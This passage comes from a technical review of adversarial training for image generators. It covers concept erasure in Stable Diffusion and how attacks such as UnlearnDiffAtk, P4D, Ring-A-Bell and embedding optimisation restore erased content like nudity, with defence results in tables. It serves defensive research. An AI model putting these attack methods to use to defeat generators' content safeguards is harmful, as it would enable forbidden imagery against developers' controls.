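The findings on codecs apply most directly to the autoencoders inside latent diffusion models. These autoencoders do not need to keep files small, but their developers could still use Chen and Ma's target and train the model to reproduce the attacked picture instead of the clean one. Repeated image editing closely resembles the recompression test, because a user who makes several edits in a row may send the same photograph through the encoder and decoder each time. A more tolerant autoencoder might reduce the accumulated damage.

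Purifiers are a poorer guide to image generation because they use only the last 10% to 15% of the noise range, where most of the picture is already visible. ADBM's fine-tuning covers at most the last 20% of the range, so its results provide no evidence about the earlier steps, in which a generator determines the image's composition. Liu and colleagues trained on all steps, so their FID of 5.19 is more relevant to generation than any of the accuracy figures.

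The training signal is also hard to transfer to image generators. AToP, ADBM and ADDT all rely on a classifier and a correct label for every picture, but an image generator usually has many acceptable outputs for the same request. A developer who wants to train one this way first has to decide which outputs count as failures.

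## Adversarial training of text-to-image models against hostile prompts

Attacks on text-to-image models alter the written prompt, rather than a picture as in attacks on codecs and purifiers. Researchers have adversarially trained these models against prompts that bring back content a developer has removed from the model, and against prompts with small spelling changes that make the model draw the wrong thing.

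### Concept erasure

Image generators learn from pictures collected on the web, so they can produce nudity or imitate a living artist's style. Developers can filter the output, but users can get around filters, and retraining on cleaned data is expensive. Concept erasure instead fine-tunes the trained model to stop it from producing a chosen concept.

Most of the defences below build on ESD ("erased stable diffusion"), which Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023. In Stable Diffusion, a text encoder turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the embedding, which guides the denoiser at every step. ESD keeps a frozen copy of the original denoiser, $\varepsilon_0$, and trains a new one to predict the following noise when the prompt names the concept $c$:

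$$\varepsilon_0(x_t)-\eta\,\big[\varepsilon_0(x_t|c)-\varepsilon_0(x_t)\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon_0(x_t)$ is the prediction for an empty prompt. The bracket is the direction in which the concept's name normally shifts the prediction, and the new model learns to shift it the opposite way, with a strength set by $\eta$.

### Why erased concepts return

ESD trains on a single name for the concept it erases, which leaves the concept partly intact under related wordings. Li, Li and colleagues (2026, *AEGIS*) erased "nudity" with ESD and measured how much the model's predictions changed for related words. The predictions changed clearly for "naked" but little for "sexual" and "erotic". Even without an attack, the resulting model still produced nudity for 20% of a set of test prompts.

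An attack can make a model produce an erased concept more often by automatically adjusting the prompt until the model's predictions resemble those that the original model made for that concept. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes between steering a model away from a concept and removing its knowledge of the concept. The attack can succeed because many erasure methods only steer the model away.

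Researchers report the attack success rate, the share of test prompts where the attack produces an image that a classifier recognises as the erased concept. Two common attacks, UnlearnDiffAtk and P4D, use the model's gradients. A third, Ring-A-Bell, works without access to the model.

### AdvUnlearn

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, put such an attack inside the training loop. Their method, AdvUnlearn, has an objective with two levels:

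$$\min_\theta\; L_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c^*)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\tilde c}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t|\tilde c)-\varepsilon_0(x_t|\tilde c)\big\|^2$$

$$\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\text{ near }c}\big\|\varepsilon_\theta(x_t|c')-\varepsilon_0(x_t|c)\big\|^2$$

The lower line is the attack, which finds the altered prompt $c^*$ that best restores the concept. The upper line trains the model to erase the concept for that prompt. The two lines optimise different quantities, so this is not a min-max problem. The attack fits the original model's predictions, while the training fits ESD's reversed target.

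The term weighted by $\gamma$ preserves the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts by penalising any change in its predictions for 243 harmless prompts $\tilde c$ of the form "a photo of" an object. SRL-VAE's originality loss similarly keeps an encoder's latents close to its old ones. Each of the 1,000 training iterations runs 30 attack steps, then updates the weights using the attacked prompt and five harmless ones.

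Zhang and colleagues tried adversarial training on the denoiser and on the text encoder. The table shows their results for erasing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success is the success rate of the UnlearnDiffAtk attack. FID and the CLIP score, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, are based on 10,000 ordinary COCO captions.

| Method | Part trained | Preserving term | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
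|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | none | – | 100% | 16.70 | 0.311 |
| ESD | Denoiser | No | 73.2% | 18.18 | 0.302 |
| Adversarial ESD | Denoiser | No | 43.5% | 26.48 | not given |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoiser | Yes | 64.8% | 19.88 | not given |
| ESD | Text encoder | No | 3.5% | 59.10 | not given |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | Yes | 21.1% | 19.34 | 0.290 |

Adversarial training of the denoiser lowered attack success by 30 points but made FID much worse. Adding the preserving term restored most of the lost quality but removed most of the robustness, leaving attack success only 8 points lower than with ESD. Adversarial training of the text encoder worked far better, though images still matched ordinary prompts less well than before.

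Plain ESD on the text encoder had the lowest attack success in the table, but its FID of 59.10 means that it badly damaged ordinary pictures. Two other methods that Zhang and colleagues tested had attack success of 2% and 7%, with FIDs of 233 and 129, and their models produced similar pictures whatever the prompt. A model that no longer follows prompts will pass any test of erasure, so attack success is not very informative without a measure of quality on other prompts.

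Zhang and colleagues did not run a control that trained the text encoder with the preserving term but on unattacked concept prompts, so we can't tell how much the adversarial search contributed to the 21.1% attack success rate. The search does seem to matter, since reducing it from 30 attack steps to one raised attack success to 28.9% and slightly worsened FID to 19.92. The one-step version also cut the time per iteration from 79 to 12 seconds.

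The choice of harmless prompts mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to remove prompts that might lead to nudity. Without this filter, attack success rose from 21.1% to 38.0%. With the filter but with object names from ImageNet instead of COCO, it was 45.1%. FID stayed near 19 throughout. A harmless-looking prompt can evidently preserve part of the concept that the other term is meant to erase. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.7 had a similar effect, increasing attack success from 13% to 37% and the CLIP score from 0.282 to 0.300.

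Narrower concepts were easier to erase. For Van Gogh's style, AdvUnlearn had an attack success rate of 2% and an FID of 16.96, compared with 36% and 18.71 for ESD. For churches, AdvUnlearn had 6% and 18.06, compared with 60% and 20.95 for ESD. AdvUnlearn's FIDs were close to the original model's 16.70. Their advantage over ESD's is not evidence that adversarial training itself improves quality, because ESD had no term for preserving quality.

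These results depend on the attacker being limited to text. An attack called CCE, which optimises an embedding directly instead of searching for words, raised the success rate against AdvUnlearn from 21% to 39% for nudity and from 2% to 28% for Van Gogh's style. This attack is possible against a model with downloadable weights, but not through a website that accepts only written prompts. The version of AdvUnlearn that trains the text encoder leaves the denoiser unchanged, so the denoiser can still generate the concept if it receives a suitable embedding.

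Keeping the denoiser unchanged lets developers put the same text encoder into other models. The encoder lowered attack success from 96% to 16% in Stable Diffusion 1.5, but only from 90% to 61% in DreamShaper, a less similar model. DreamShaper's FID also rose from 23.01 to 27.40.

### RACE

Attacks on models with an erased concept usually optimise over many denoising steps. In *R.A.C.E*, Kim, Min and Yang (2024) found that a perturbation computed at a single step can be enough to bring back the concept, which makes the search fast enough for adversarial training. RACE uses PGD to perturb the concept's embedding by at most 0.1 per value, then trains the denoiser to give ESD's target for the perturbed embedding.

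The target stays the same when the embedding changes, so this is an invariance penalty. That suits erasure, because every wording of the forbidden concept should produce the same result. Letting the target move with the perturbation worsened FID from 25.16 to 33.12.

Each cell below gives the result for ESD, then for RACE. Attack success is for UnlearnDiffAtk.

| Erased concept | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
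|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh | 36% → 4% | 19.16 → 20.65 | 0.800 → 0.802 |
| Nudity | 80% → 47% | 18.88 → 25.16 | 0.793 → 0.745 |
| Violence | 79% → 68% | 21.55 → 28.71 | 0.783 → 0.737 |
| Church | 68% → 38% | 19.68 → 23.92 | 0.790 → 0.773 |
| Parachute | 60% → 38% | 19.72 → 26.42 | 0.787 → 0.757 |

RACE has no preserving term, and its nudity result is very close to that of the AdvUnlearn version without one, which had an attack success rate of 43.5% and an FID of 26.48. Two groups therefore found nearly the same drop in image quality from adversarially training the denoiser with the ESD loss alone.

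Van Gogh's style was again the exception. Kim and colleagues suggest this is because ESD erases styles by changing only the layers that take the prompt as input, but erases other concepts by changing the rest of the denoiser. They also tried to protect quality by penalising changes to the weights. For nudity, this improved FID only from 25.16 to 24.42, while attack success rose from 47% to 62%. Preserving the model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, as AdvUnlearn does, may be more effective than limiting changes to its weights, but nobody compared the two penalties under the same conditions.

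### Receler

*Receler* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2023) limited the damage by changing less of the model. It froze Stable Diffusion and added small "eraser" networks after the layers that take in the prompt. The erasers have 0.37% as many weights as the denoiser. Training alternates between an attack, which learns an addition to the concept's embedding that brings the erased concept back, and an update to the erasers, which learn to remove it again.

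A second loss penalises any output from the erasers outside the parts of the picture that the denoiser's attention maps link to the concept's name. When the concept is "car", for example, the road and the sky should not change.

Huang and colleagues tested each part separately by erasing the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. The first column of results shows how often the erased object still appeared when the prompt paraphrased its name, for example by describing a stealth bomber instead of saying "airplane". The second shows how often the other nine objects appeared when requested.

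| Version | Erased object appears | Other objects appear |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87.9% | 87.9% |
| Erasers only | 34.9% | 77.4% |
| With the location loss | 26.3% | 79.8% |
| With adversarial prompts | 20.9% | 76.2% |
| With both | 17.6% | 82.1% |

This is the cleanest test of adversarial training in the three papers because it changes one part at a time. Adversarial prompts alone made erasure more thorough but slightly worsened the generation of other objects. Combining them with the location loss improved both. The 2.3-point gain on other objects could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large drop in quality.

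AdvUnlearn, RACE and Receler all have published results for nudity under P4D. Each cell gives ESD's result in the same study, then the defence's.

| Defence | P4D attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvUnlearn, text encoder | 71.3% → 19.7% | 18.18 → 19.34 | 0.302 → 0.290 |
| RACE | 75% → 49% | 18.88 → 25.16 | 0.793 → 0.745 |
| Receler | 54.3% → 31.2% | 15.31 → 14.10 | 30.24 → 31.02 |

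The studies used different numbers of pictures and different scales for the CLIP score, so only the changes within a row are comparable. RACE, the only method without a term or design that protects other content, lost the most quality. Receler's FID was slightly better than the original model's 14.27.

### Loss of quality on other prompts

A developer who erases the concept of churches from a model wants it to fail on prompts for churches, but any loss of quality on other prompts is a side effect. FID and CLIP scores on COCO captions measure the average side effect, but they can miss damage concentrated in content that resembles the erased concept.

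RACE's results suggest that adversarial training to erase one concept can damage a model's ability to draw others. When Kim and colleagues used RACE to erase parachutes, a classifier recognised the requested object in 41% of pictures of other classes, compared with 57% after ordinary ESD. The figures were 35% and 45% when they erased golf balls, and 53% and 57% when they erased churches. They think training on the whole neighbourhood of an embedding also affects nearby concepts.

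Receler's figures for single classes fit this explanation. Erasing "airplane" barely changed how often the other nine objects appeared, from 88.8% of pictures with the original model to 88.4%. Erasing "dog" reduced the figure from 87.4% to 74.7%. Six of the ten classes are animals, so most of the other objects were similar to a dog.

*Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (2026) tests for a related side effect: the loss of harmless things that often appear with the erased concept. For nudity, these could include people in general. Its comparison covers eleven earlier methods, including AdvUnlearn and STEREO, a newer robust method. STEREO resisted attacks well but made the model much less useful.

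### Later tests of these defences

*Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), the one direct retest of Receler's nudity erasure, confirmed its reported robustness to Ring-A-Bell. The attack succeeded 1.4% of the time, compared with 1.1% in Huang and colleagues' tests. UnlearnDiffAtk, which Huang and colleagues had not used, succeeded 19.1% of the time against Receler and 76.4% of the time against ESD.

The same experiments show that the starting noise matters as well as the prompt, because some noise brings back an erased concept more readily than other noise. When the training procedure chose its noise adaptively, UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate fell from 76.4% to 23.3% against ESD and from 19.1% to 11.9% against Receler. With this change, ESD came close to the robustness of AdvUnlearn without training on adversarial prompts.

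The retests of AdvUnlearn are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues list its attack success as 64.79%, compared with the published 21.13%. The higher figure is exactly what Zhang and colleagues had reported for the weaker version, which trains the denoiser, so it is not evidence that the text-encoder version failed. Li and colleagues also changed the target that the model learns in place of the erased concept. Their new target, optimised to lie near the centre of the concept's related meanings, lowered attack success from 64.79% to 5.63%, which suggests that the choice of target limited the defence as much as the choice of attack did.

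Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, found that time-saving shortcuts weaken the attacks used in training. AdvUnlearn draws one random combination of noise and denoising step for each attack step, and RACE reuses a single combination throughout. Yin and colleagues compared both shortcuts with an attack that used ten combinations per step, running each on partly erased models and scoring how closely the resulting pictures matched the concept. The average CLIP score was 26.2 for the ten-combination attack, 25.0 for AdvUnlearn's shortcut and 23.8 for RACE's. A defence trained with either shortcut may therefore never be trained against some of the prompts that restore the concept. However, the test used only 10 attack steps, while AdvUnlearn normally uses 30, so it may exaggerate AdvUnlearn's weakness.

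The least favourable results come from a larger model, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (2026) reports tests in which AdvUnlearn and STEREO were each used to erase several objects from SDXL. Both resulting models still often produced the objects, and attacks often succeeded. An audit that bypassed the text input also found the erased concepts' visual features still in the model. This is expected for a defence that trains only the text encoder.

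These methods are hard to rank because they have been tested under different conditions. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) compared seven methods, including Receler, on 33 concepts and found that none was best in every respect. Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026), in *eval-unlearn*, built a common test system for twelve methods because earlier studies had used different data, measures and settings. Even a standard test shows only that particular attacks failed. According to *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), earlier methods for mathematically guaranteeing robustness had not been applied to text-to-image generation.

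### Robust text encoders

Small changes to a prompt can also spoil the picture for a user who wants nothing forbidden. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, trained CLIP text encoders to resist changes of a few characters. Their method, LEAF, minimises

$$\max_{S'}\;\big\|f_0(S)-f_\theta(S')\big\|^2$$

where $S$ is the original caption, $S'$ an altered version, $f_0$ the original encoder and $f_\theta$ the new one. As in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' work on tokenizers, the fixed target keeps the encoder compatible with the rest of the system, so the denoiser needs no retraining.

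The attack is not allowed to create new English words. Without this rule, it could change "bear" to "beer", and a picture of beer would then be the correct response. An encoder trained to ignore such changes would fail to distinguish words with different meanings. Training without the rule lowered ImageNet classification accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it lowered accuracy only to 72.6%.

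Abad Rocamora and colleagues then put the encoders into two image generators and attacked COCO captions with the changes that moved each encoder's embedding furthest. Each cell in the table is the CLIP score between the original caption and the generated image, first with the ordinary encoder and then with LEAF.

| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 → 31.00 | 31.90 → 31.80 |
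| 1 | 27.53 → 27.96 | 28.33 → 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 → 25.23 | 24.65 → 27.14 |
| 4 | 17.42 → 20.25 | 19.07 → 22.45 |

On unaltered prompts, LEAF lowered scores only slightly, by 1.6% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.3% for SDXL. It gave only partial protection against attacks. Changing two characters still lowered SDXL's score by 4.7 points with LEAF, compared with 7.3 without it. On a second set of captions, Flickr30k, LEAF slightly lowered Stable Diffusion 1.5's score under one-character attacks, from 30.72 to 30.37, but raised it under two-character attacks. These tests don't include FID, so they are a better measure of whether a picture fits its caption than of whether it looks realistic.

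The attacks targeted each encoder separately, so the LEAF results do not rely on perturbations made for another network. But the attacker optimised the embedding rather than the finished image, and could change only characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out whole-word replacements because these often change a caption's meaning.

LEAF also made harmless captions less likely to produce pictures that a safety filter flagged. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it reduced the share of flagged pictures from 2.16% to 0.62% when two characters in the caption were changed. This does not make LEAF a defence against people who want forbidden content, because it trains the encoder to recover the meaning of damaged prompts, which could include a misspelled request for nudity. AdvUnlearn instead trains the encoder to lose the meaning of certain prompts.
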